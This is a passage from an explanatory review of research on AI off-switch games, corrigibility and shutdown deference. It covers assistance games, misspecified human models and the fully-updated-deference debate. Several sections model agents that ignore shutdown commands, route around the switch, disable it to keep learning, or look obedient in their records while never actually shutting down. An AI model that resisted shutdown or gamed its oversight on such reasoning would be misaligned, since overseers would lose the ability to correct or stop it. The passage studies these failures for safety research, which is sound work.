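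Von Sydow and colleagues also found that the order of the evidence can matter. In their simulations, an agent with fixed trust returned to its original belief after one report for a claim and one against it, but an agent that revised its trust did not. Order also matters for a robot that allows for a shared fault but stores its beliefs about the fault and about the person as two separate numbers. It gives the fault a probability of 0.20 after a press followed by a silence, and 0.13 after a silence followed by a press. A robot that kept track of how the two beliefs depend on each other would return to 0.10 in both cases.

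### Obedience over a long series of orders

Milli and colleagues studied how obedience changes when a robot keeps learning from orders. At each step, the human orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. The robot learns about θ only from the orders. In the version they analyse, the robot's action at one step doesn't affect the next.

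The two measures are obedience, which is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered, and the autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward the robot can expect than if it followed the order.

In Theorem 1, the optimal robot averages θ over its current beliefs and picks the best action for that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, and is zero at every step only if the robot always does what the human says. This is because the robot can always follow the order, so it disobeys only if it expects to do better.

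Theorem 2 describes the long run. If the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage approaches its maximum, the average gap in reward between the best action and the one the human orders. Its obedience approaches the rate at which the human's orders are optimal.

The optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational (Theorem 3). A rational human always orders the best action for the true θ, so the robot can rule out every θ for which at least one order was not the best. The latest order is then best for every remaining θ. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that assigns the true θ nonzero probability will eventually learn enough to recognise the errors.

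In the simulations, the human chose among 10 actions, each with 10 random features, and θ was also random. The human was noisily rational with β = 2, so by the noise formula they ordered the best action somewhat less than half the time. The robot estimated θ as the value that made the orders so far most probable. As it learned, its advantage rose to the maximum and its obedience fell, until it followed orders only when they were optimal. With a noisier human, the advantage was eventually larger but took longer to develop, because each order carried less information.

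This robot is most obedient early on. Milli and colleagues prove that it will follow the first order from a noisily rational human if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. They consider this a useful safeguard because the robot gives people the benefit of the doubt when it knows least. A robot could also obey every order for a fixed number of initial rounds without reducing the advantage it eventually reaches.

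Milli and colleagues count the fall in obedience as a gain because the orders the robot comes to ignore are the mistaken ones. A blindly obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders, and the worse that person's decisions are, the more they lose by having such a robot. The fall in obedience is a gain only if the robot's model of people is right.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown commands. In the running example, a robot that had learned exactly which jobs were bad would obey 68 per cent of a reliable person's presses and 10 per cent of a careless person's, but the presses would no longer affect what it did. A person who saw the robot ignore a third of their commands could not easily tell whether it had learned what they want or, like the robot that judged each job separately, had wrongly decided that they were careless.

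### A shutdown command with 99 rounds left

Most off-switch models, including *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, have a single round. In the LessWrong forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examine what happens when a game lasts longer, people make mistakes, or asking carries a penalty. Their agent can respond to a shutdown command by switching itself off, carrying on, or doing nothing for the rest of the round.

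In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. Action *a* is worth −1 each time and action *b* is worth +1, but the agent knows neither value. It proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that *a* isn't worth doing. In a one-round game, it would then switch itself off. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing until the next round and then propose *b*, so it ignores the command even though it believes the human was right about *a*.

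The human has only two replies, so "shut down" has to cover both "don't do that" and "there is nothing useful for you to do". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which tells the agent to drop the proposal but stay on. If *b* is worth doing, a rational human will say "wait". A shutdown command then means that no available action is worth doing, so the agent has no reason to stay on.

A shutdown that lasts for one round, as in the contextual-bandit game, would have much the same effect as "wait", because the agent could obey and still propose *b* in the next round. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead makes shutdown permanent in its multi-round game, and defines an agent as corrigible only if either player can cause shutdown at every round. A mistaken shutdown then prevents everything the agent could have done afterwards, so an agent that maximises reward has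 much more reason to resist.

The "wait" reply restores deference only if the human uses it correctly. Freedman and Gleave imagine someone who lets 90 per cent of worthwhile plans go ahead but mistakenly orders a shutdown for the other 10 per cent. An agent that knows this may sometimes ignore the command. They expect the problem to get worse as plans get longer, because people find long plans harder to judge.

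A rough calculation shows how much the length of the game matters. Suppose the agent thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If *b* is good, the human mistakenly says "shut down" instead of "wait" 10 per cent of the time. If *b* is bad, the human always says "shut down". After a shutdown command, the probability that *b* is good is about 0.09. Suppose the agent stays on and proposes *b* anyway. If *b* is good, the human has a 90 per cent chance of approving it, and it is then worth 99 over the remaining rounds. If *b* is bad, the human just tells the agent to stop again. Staying on is therefore worth at least 8 on average. The agent would still gain something if the chance of error were very small, because it loses nothing by asking again.

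The game unrealistically assigns a value of 0 to both being off and doing nothing. People often shut a machine down because they want it off, for instance because it is overheating or they no longer trust it. In this calculation, the agent would obey if staying on after a correct command lost more than about 9.

Freedman and Gleave suggest keeping the decisions simple enough for people to judge reliably. The human would approve only plans in which the agent asks again before every small action. But then the amount of feedback grows with the number of rounds, and they describe a robot that checks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If asking takes people's time, the best policy is to ask less often. In the running example, the robot gains 0.145 by waiting for a person known to be reliable, so it should ask only if the loss from asking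 is smaller than that.

They find it somewhat reassuring that an agent that ignores a shutdown in their long game typically pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human rejected. This reassurance depends on the agent accepting that the action was bad, and the robot that had decided the person was careless went ahead and drilled the holes.

One commenter on the post argued that human irrationality matters less than whether the agent models it correctly. If the agent knows exactly how a person errs, it can still interpret their commands correctly. On this view, the agent that stays on in the calculation above has done nothing wrong, since the person can expect to benefit. People who want the off switch to work regardless of the agent's beliefs would disagree.

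The same commenter doubted that it is safe to judge an AI by its small actions. People might approve every bit that it sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message would do. Freedman agreed, and added that nobody knows which scale is right. Bending one piece of wire, making paperclips and running a whole factory can each count as a single action.

The commenter also thought that assistance games allow only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective. The commenter wanted people to be able to make corrections at every higher level too. For the robot that distrusts its owner, this might mean correcting how it interprets presses, since another press would only make it trust the owner less. Responding to the commenter's general scepticism, Gleave said that strict corrigibility may be neither attainable nor desirable,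 and preferred an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated.

### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent learns when to defer through repeated play. At each step, the trained agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses whether to go ahead or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee the agent. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks.

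In one experiment, Overman and Bayati put lava in the path of an agent that had already learned a route across a grid. A simulated human could replace the agent's proposed move with a random one that avoided the lava, but knew nothing about the goal. The two players learned independently. The agent learned to ask near the lava and go ahead elsewhere, and the human learned to oversee it near the lava. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play these roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and found fewer safety violations.

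They also prove, more generally, that if the agent gains by asking less often, the human can't lose from that change, provided two conditions hold. A single shared function must track how each player's own changes of policy affect that player, and the burden of asking must meet a further condition. They present these conditions as a specification for designers to meet, and don't expect them to hold automatically.

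In these experiments, deference grows where it prevents harm and disappears where it doesn't. But the agent doesn't need to work out whether the human was right to intervene, because the game's reward already includes a penalty for safety violations. A robot that had to infer from button presses that lava was bad would still face the problem of judging outcomes by its own estimate.

In the contextual-bandit game, the human also learns from experience when to intervene. A warehouse robot knows that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator thinks the chance of such a hazard is only 30 per cent. A safe pick is worth 430 to them and a hazardous one loses 840, so they expect a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The robot doesn't ask, because asking takes effort and would change nothing.

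If the robot keeps working, the operator sees what happens. A hazardous pick topples the stack or drops the item 90 per cent of the time, and a safe one never does, so the operator usually learns about the hazard after one accident. When outcomes are less clear, the average number of rounds needed is roughly the required change in the operator's log odds divided by the information each round provides.

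The robot can avoid some of this damage by asking whenever it knows of a hazard. In the paper's repeated version, the operator ignores the first request because they have already decided how to respond, but then learns what a request means and, from the next round on, stops the robot. If an avoided accident is worth 840, asking reduces the reward by 100, and rewards shrink by 10 per cent per round, this policy is better than never asking if the robot thinks there is at least a 13 per cent chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous pick. The paper leaves open how best to combine requests with learning from accidents.

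## When the agent's model of people is wrong

Most of the robots so far considered the truth possible, even if they gave it little weight. A *misspecified model* gives the truth no probability, or misdescribes how people's behaviour depends on what they want. An agent with such a model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still misread every shutdown command.

### A reward function with the wrong sign

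Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined how a programming error affects an agent that learns its objective from people. In the first of several small games, the agent chooses between a safe path, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent maximises 2 + 52θ and values the risky path at either 2 or 54. The agent learns about θ from the human's orders and assumes that people err less than 1 per cent of the time, but it does not consider that its reward function might be wrong.

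The faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of all games, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This alone lowers the average result by 2.5.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path, where the human can order a shutdown worth 0. The faulty agent ignores the order because no belief about θ would make stopping look better than carrying on. Since carrying on looks best for both values of θ, the agent is certain that the human has ordered the shutdown by mistake. It expects such a mistake to be equally likely for either value, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the order doesn't change its belief about θ.

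The table compares this agent with two others. In each version, the human orders the agent to take the safe path and orders a shutdown if it takes the risky one.

| Version | What the faulty agent does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Carries on | −1.5 |
| Its code forces it to obey a shutdown order | Stops | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can go around the switch | Goes around | −1.5 |

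In the second version, a sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, which gives the 0.9. In the third, the faulty agent avoids the switch because a person might press it by mistake. It assigns this a very low probability, but expects no benefit from passing the switch that could outweigh even a small risk. Better orders would help a little in the first and third versions, but could not raise the average above −1.05.

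Carey also tried changing the agent's rewards. If the reward for shutdown is 100, even a sound agent heads for the switch, and the human gets nothing. If shutdown gives the agent the same reward as carrying on, small differences in reward decide the result. The faulty agent accepts shutdown if the detour would lose it 0.01, but takes the detour if doing so would gain it 0.01, for instance by putting the switch's hardware to another use.

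### An error the agent cannot suspect

The faulty agent gives zero probability to being wrong, and under Bayes' rule no number of shutdown orders can raise a probability of zero. Suppose instead that it gave a 1 per cent probability to the reward function its designers intended, and thought that people order a shutdown by mistake once in 300 times. The order would raise the probability that carrying on loses 50 from 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent. Carrying on would then have an expected value of about −19, so the agent would stop. But if it gave the intended function a probability of only 0.1 per cent, the order would raise the probability of the loss to 13 per cent. The agent would carry on, because it would still see a good chance of gaining 54. A small amount of doubt is therefore not enough to make the agent stop when the mistaken reward function makes an action look very valuable.

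Theorem 1 of the off-switch game does not protect people from this agent, because it averages over the agent's own beliefs, and the faulty agent is doing well according to those beliefs. Carey points out that the guarantees in Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. both assume that the agent's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence.

To be safe in this way, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey argues that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will rely on approximations, which may contain errors. People want an off switch partly to protect against such errors. A wrong prior could cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. Carey chose the probabilities and losses in these games to make a point, so the games show that the failure in them is possible, not how common it would be.

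### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

A wrong noise level β can be much less harmful. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acts the same whatever β it assumes if it estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the human's orders most probable. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an order depends only on θ/β, so assuming twice the true β doubles the robot's estimate of θ. This doubles the estimated value of every action, so the best action stays the same.

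The Bayes-optimal robot also has a prior over θ, and β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to that prior. In the rug example, with β = 1, a press raised the probability that the rug mattered from 10 to 29 per cent, and the robot stopped. If it had assumed β = 4, the same press would have raised the probability to only 16 per cent. Carrying on would still have been worth about +0.22, so the robot would have crossed the rug. A maximum-likelihood robot choosing between the same two explanations would stop with either value of β, because a press is always more probable if the rug matters.

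However, the maximum-likelihood robot gets this robustness by ignoring its prior, so it would also stop for someone who pressed almost at random. The result also concerns only which action to choose after an order arrives. In the off-switch game, the agent must decide whether to wait for an order, and β strongly affects that decision. The agent from the earlier table, with a best guess of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, gains 0.21 by waiting for a person with β = 1, but it bypasses that person if it wrongly believes that β is 4.

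### Other wrong assumptions about behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the field's standard models of behaviour can tolerate. A model in which people always choose the best option tolerates none. The noisily rational model still ranks every course of action correctly if its noise parameter β is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a wrong noise level only rescales the learned reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the method's size limit.

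The noisily rational model can be less accurate if the robot only has to identify the best option. The robot will identify it correctly for anyone who takes each option some of the time and the best one most often. The nervous passenger described earlier meets this condition because they press for 95 per cent of actions worth −1 and 25 per cent of actions worth +1.

A complacent supervisor might stop only 30 per cent of bad actions and 1 per cent of good ones. After enough observations, a robot that assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 would value the bad actions at about +0.85 and the good ones at about +4.6. It would rank the actions correctly but think that all of them were worth doing. This is a serious error because an off switch is meant to separate actions that are better than stopping from those that are worse. The robot would also dismiss the supervisor's presses as noise, although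 they are strong evidence that an action is bad.

When people press because of what they expect to happen later, the robot also has to assume how much they discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny error in this assumption removes any guarantee that the robot will infer a roughly correct reward function. Suppose the robot assumes that people value a reward one step away at 0.95 of its full amount. It then can't tell whether their reward function includes a bonus of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, because the two would cancel out. But if people actually use 0.96, the penalty counts as 960, and each visit loses 10. Larger bonuses and penalties can make this discrepancy as large as you like. The same problem arises if the robot is slightly wrong about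 how actions change the world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says both results are likely to apply to most models of behaviour.

These are worst cases. A robot would have some protection if its prior made bonuses of 950 very unlikely, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results.

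Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct a case in which an almost correct model of the human leads to a badly wrong reward, but it requires the human to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed. They then prove that, under a further condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

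The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and *c* is a constant that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less likely as the reward for something rises, further increases in that reward never make the action more likely again. Small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward in simulated gridworlds and a lunar-lander game, with both artificial biases and real human demonstrations.

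Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure, because a very small reward function and its negative are close together but favour opposite behaviour. This matters little for a single action, since the robot does little harm by getting the sign wrong when the action's value is near zero. The complacent supervisor is a bigger worry, because their behaviour is far from the noisily rational model and the bound is reassuring only for small errors.

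### Missing features and the burn-in test

A robot may also lack a feature for something people care about, as the robot arm lacked one for tilt. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with too few features were less obedient than robots with the right model, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the right model, and eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

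Some robots follow an order only if it would be the best choice under at least one set of weights on their features. Suppose such a robot can turn a boiler up, turn it down or stop, and scores these options on warmth and fuel use. Turning it up scores +1 on both, turning it down scores −1 on both, and stopping scores 0 on both. Whatever the weights, stopping is never better than both of the other options. If someone smells gas and tells the robot to stop, it will treat the order as a mistake. If it also had a feature for whether the boiler is burning gas at all, a large enough weight on that feature would make stopping the best choice.

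Milli and colleagues have the robot test for missing features during an initial burn-in period, when it obeys every order. For each order, the robot works out whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have obeyed it had it been the first order received. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the robot would have refused too many orders, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. With a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

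The test works best when the robot has few features. With ten actions and a single feature, only the actions with the most or least of that feature can be best, so the robot would fail to explain most orders that depended on something else. But with nine or more independent features, each action is best under some set of weights. The robot can explain any order, so it will pass the test even if it lacks the one feature that matters. Adding features, as advised, therefore makes robots more obedient at first, but also makes this test less likely to detect a problem.

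Carey gives a different kind of counterexample. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly during the burn-in, then performs the worse action indefinitely. For example, a robot might record both "shut down" and "pause for a second" as "stop", and carry out every "stop" by pausing. It would pass the test but never shut down, and its records would show that it had obeyed every command.

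### One record of presses, several explanations

Even a robot with every relevant feature faces a deeper problem, because more than one explanation can fit the same pattern of shutdowns. If a person stops 95 per cent of the robot's noisy jobs and 5 per cent of its quiet ones over hundreds of jobs, at least three explanations fit.

| Noisy jobs | Quiet jobs | The person | If told to stop a noisy job |
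|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Judges well but sometimes slips | Stop |
| Good | Good | Fears noise for no good reason | Carry on |
| Good | Bad | Nearly always picks the worse option | Carry on |

All three give the record the same probability, so the robot keeps the odds it started with, and another thousand jobs would not change them. The careless person in earlier examples was easier to identify because they pressed at random, and random presses eventually look different from good judgement.

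Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. The theorem holds even if the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation.

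The possible harm is large. Whatever the robot decides to do, some reward function fits everything it has seen and makes its result fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, so every press is right by definition. And every explanation has an almost equally simple counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses the opposite of what would serve them. The third row of the table is related to the first in this way.

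They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because a program would need a great deal of detail to separate bias from preference. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an example of *anchoring*. The program would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complicated account of human wants and biases might be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, just as complicated physical laws might be the shortest way to describe what we observe. Even then, the explanation with both signs reversed would be only slightly longer.

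A robot can still predict presses, since all the explanations predict the same ones. It could know exactly when someone will press the off switch and still not know whether it should want to be stopped. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that we can still know something about what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

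For an off switch, one such assumption is that nobody is more likely to stop a good action than a bad one. The earlier proof that a press can't make an action look better relied on this. The assumption rules out the third row of the table but not the second, so the robot could still attribute every press to an irrational fear of noise.

### Telling wants from mistakes

One approach is to assume some things about how people plan and learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person might consistently do the opposite of what they want. So the paper adds a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

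Knowing what someone wants would help with the noise example. If they ask for a smoothie and then stop the blender 19 times out of 20, the robot has good evidence that they fear noise enough to stop a machine even when they want what it is making. If they let the blender run, their decisions to stop other noisy jobs are more likely to reflect what they want. But as Shah and colleagues point out, people may have different biases in different tasks, so what the robot learns in the kitchen may not apply to drilling.

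Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned how these people planned and then inferred what they wanted. It could do better than a method that assumed the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The result probably reflects the limits of planning networks in 2019 more than an inability of machines to learn human biases.

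If the robot does know someone's bias, the bias can help it learn what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a robot that knows they are overoptimistic learns which one they prefer.

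A robot could also adjust for bias only where it expects it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this when training language models on human judgements. It replaces the fixed noise level with one that depends on the context, treating people as less rational in situations where psychological experiments have found them to be so. This improved the learned reward even when the method detected bias imperfectly. A robot with an off switch could give less weight to presses made in a panic. But people also panic when something really is going wrong, so this rule could lead the robot to discount the most important presses.

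Other kinds of feedback may reveal biases that button presses don't. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect one more than the other. For example, a robot could ask a person the next morning whether they were glad they had stopped it. If they regularly regret stopping it when it was noisy, but not at other times, that suggests they stopped it out of fear of the noise. The robot must still assume that people judge better in the morning. If the same fear affects every kind of feedback, combining the feedback in a single model, as Jeon and colleagues propose, would not reveal it.

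Armstrong considers whether people could help a machine begin to tell biases from preferences by labelling a few examples of each. In the optimistic case, these labels would let it understand psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic case, some biases are too similar to preferences for a few labels to distinguish them, and the machine makes large errors wherever it has no labels. Armstrong thinks anchoring may be such a bias, because it is formally very close to a matter of taste.

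People may also change while the robot is learning about them. A new owner might stop a robot often in the first week because they don't yet know what it can do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who get better at choosing over time. If the robot knows only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option they prefer in each situation, but generally nothing more. With an off switch, it could eventually learn which actions to stop, but not how bad they are. It needs to know how bad they are to decide whether preventing them is worth a few false presses.

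A robot could also test people instead of only watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that sees which options a user chooses but not how those choices turn out. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes 40 per cent of its failures for successes. The user then sees it as succeeding 70 per cent of the time and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often, so the AI cannot tell the two users apart however long it watches.

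The AI can learn more by making the chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures they didn't expect, will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that with enough forced failures, the AI can tell these two users apart as reliably as it needs to, provided the user starts out confident enough in the option. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what the user expects. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

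A supervisor with confirmation bias might trust a robot so much that they overlook its mistakes, and the robot would then be wrong to take their silence as approval. The robot could test for this by making mistakes on purpose and seeing whether anyone stops it. Few people would want a robot to do this in their home on its own initiative, but its designers could introduce harmless faults in a trial the supervisor has agreed to and measure how often the supervisor presses the off switch.

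## Whether deference survives once the agent has learned all it can

A robot that watches people, questions them and sometimes tests them will eventually run out of useful things to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, argues that an agent that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If this argument is right, such an agent may stop deferring well before it has finished learning. An agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for a human decision, and Milli and colleagues' simulated robots obeyed less as they learned more.

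### What the agent can do when people reach for the button

Suppose an agent believes that one of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, is right, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome comes close to the best on all three. The agent also believes that people left to themselves will bring about something that scores fairly well on whichever function is right.

The agent begins to favour *U*₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong, which leaves *U*₂ and *U*₃ with a probability of one half each. Unlike in the off-switch game, shutdown has a nonzero value here, because people go on pursuing what they want after the agent is off.

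Suppose the agent would score 100 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. A compromise between *U*₂ and *U*₃ would score 50 on each, and people would score 60 on the right function.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing *U*₁ | 0 |
| Switch to *U*₂ | 50 |
| Switch to *U*₃ | 50 |
| Compromise between *U*₂ and *U*₃ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |

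In general, the agent prefers shutdown to the other four options if

½*U*₂(*c*) + ½*U*₃(*c*) < ½*U*₂(*v*₂) + ½*U*₃(*v*₃),

where *c* is the outcome of the best compromise, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if *U*₂ or *U*₃ were right. The agent can therefore accept shutdown even if it thinks people are much less capable than it is. They would be aiming at the right target, while the agent would have to aim between two.

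The condition fails if a compromise works well. If *U*₂ counts paperclips and *U*₃ counts staples, a universe filled with half of each would probably score higher on average than anything people would do. The condition is easier to meet when the agent has many incompatible candidates. With a hundred equally likely ones, a compromise might score only 1 on each, so the agent should defer to people who would score 2.

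### The option of learning first

A sixth option is to avoid shutdown, gather more evidence, and then pursue whichever function turns out to be right. If the agent has a probability *q* of finding out, and otherwise falls back on the compromise, this is worth 50 + 50*q*, which is more than 60 if *q* is above 0.2. The agent has good reason to expect a higher *q*, because it already believes that people behave differently depending on which function is right, so it can learn by watching them.

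Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of "The Off-Switch Game" that a robot with sources of information other than the human's decision might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

The sixth option also explains why an agent that is still uncertain might resist shutdown. It can't predict whether it will end up favouring *U*₂ or *U*₃, but it can predict that either way it will expect to score 100 by acting and 60 by letting people take over. It can therefore conclude that it should stay on before it learns which one it will favour. The argument on Arbital is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore respond to shutdown as if it had already finished learning.

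That conclusion depends on what resisting would do. If avoiding shutdown led to a struggle that lowered the score by 30, the agent would resist only if *q* were above 0.8. It would also have less reason to resist a shutdown it expected to be temporary. An agent might defer for a long time under these conditions, but its reason would be that it currently expects a lower score from resisting.

### Why a press is just one more observation

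In the off-switch game, pressing the switch stops the agent. An agent that is free to carry on can instead update its probabilities on the press and act on the result. It may then give up *U*₁. It is much harder to see why the press should lead it to conclude that its revised view, which already takes the press into account, will be worse than people's.

Suppose an agent considers three functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, equally likely to be the right one. People stop it 95 per cent of the time when it is pursuing a wrong function and 5 per cent of the time when it is pursuing the right one. If they stop it while it is pursuing *U*₁ and again while it is pursuing *U*₂, it gives *U*₃ a probability of 0.90. If they then stop it while it is pursuing *U*₃, each function's probability returns to one third, because whichever is right, exactly one of the three stops was a mistake. If people want something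 other than these three functions, all three stops were correct, but the agent's beliefs are the same as before the first.

The result changes if the agent starts with a 1 per cent probability that none of the three is right. Three presses raise this to 16 per cent, and three more raise it to 78 per cent. An agent that has no idea what else people might want would then have a good reason to let them decide. But if its designers tell it what the other possibilities are, it can try to find out which of those is right, and the sixth option becomes attractive again.

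To keep deferring once it has learned all it can, the agent would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong however it corrects for the error, except when it concludes that it should shut down. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will turn out to be wrong. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason here, and it is unclear whether any of their answers would help with shutdown.

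### Russell's reply

Russell does not assume that the agent will finish learning. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the machine may learn more about human values as it goes along, but "it may never achieve complete certainty". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls uncertainty about our objectives crucial to building provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence, so he means this to apply to very capable agents too.

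But uncertainty about the reward function can make an agent defer only while the agent can still learn more about it. Russell explains that once the agent can learn nothing more, its best policy is the same as if it knew for certain that the reward was the average of the remaining possibilities.

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a disagreement on this point. On one side is CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded and where assistance games are a main line of research. On the other are MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander illustrates MIRI's argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It guesses blue, and people rush to switch it off. It asks what their favourite colour is and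 learns that it is red. This resolves its only uncertainty, but it then makes red paperclips, which are no closer to what people want.

Russell replies that an agent should begin with a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and converge gradually. Until it converges, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. It should never be absolutely certain of something false, as the paperclip AI is. That could happen only if its designers gave it a prior under which people certainly want paperclips and only the colour is uncertain.

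Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure of its goal, and would score 50 instead of 100 if it were wrong. By its own estimate, finding out is worth at most 0.5, so it won't try if the effort outweighs that. If a bad prior has made it overconfident and the real chance of error is 40 per cent, finding out would be worth 20. The agent decides whether to keep learning using the same beliefs that may need correcting.

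Even a tiny doubt about something important would be worth investigating for a very long time. An agent whose work will last a billion years gives up only a millionth of that time if it spends a thousand years on one question. But the paperclip AI might spend those thousand years making sure about the exact shade of red, because an agent only investigates the doubts it has.

Russell also questions whether the agent would need to resist. It could propose only to keep observing, and let people decide whether to allow that. If observing is harmless, people have little reason to object. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent should take a shutdown command as evidence that it is doing harm, and stop.

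This is a good reply if some of the agent's candidate reward functions make staying on to observe harmful. Under all three functions in the Arbital example, staying on to learn is better than shutting down, so the agent would read a button press meant to stop it observing as a mistake, whichever function it believed. Russell says an agent that is certain what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and acting, but this too assumes that the agent expects the human to decide correctly.

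### Is the problem only a wrong prior?

Some defenders of assistance games argue that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. In the Arbital example, none of the three functions is exactly what people want, so the agent gives no probability to what they actually want. If the correct function were among the three, an agent that learned all it could would end up pursuing it. By refusing to shut down, it would bring people 100 instead of 60, and they would have no reason to complain. On this view, one real difficulty is writing a prior that includes what people want. The other is that keeping beliefs accurate takes effort, so developers under competitive pressure may favour systems that act effectively over systems that keep checking whether they are right.

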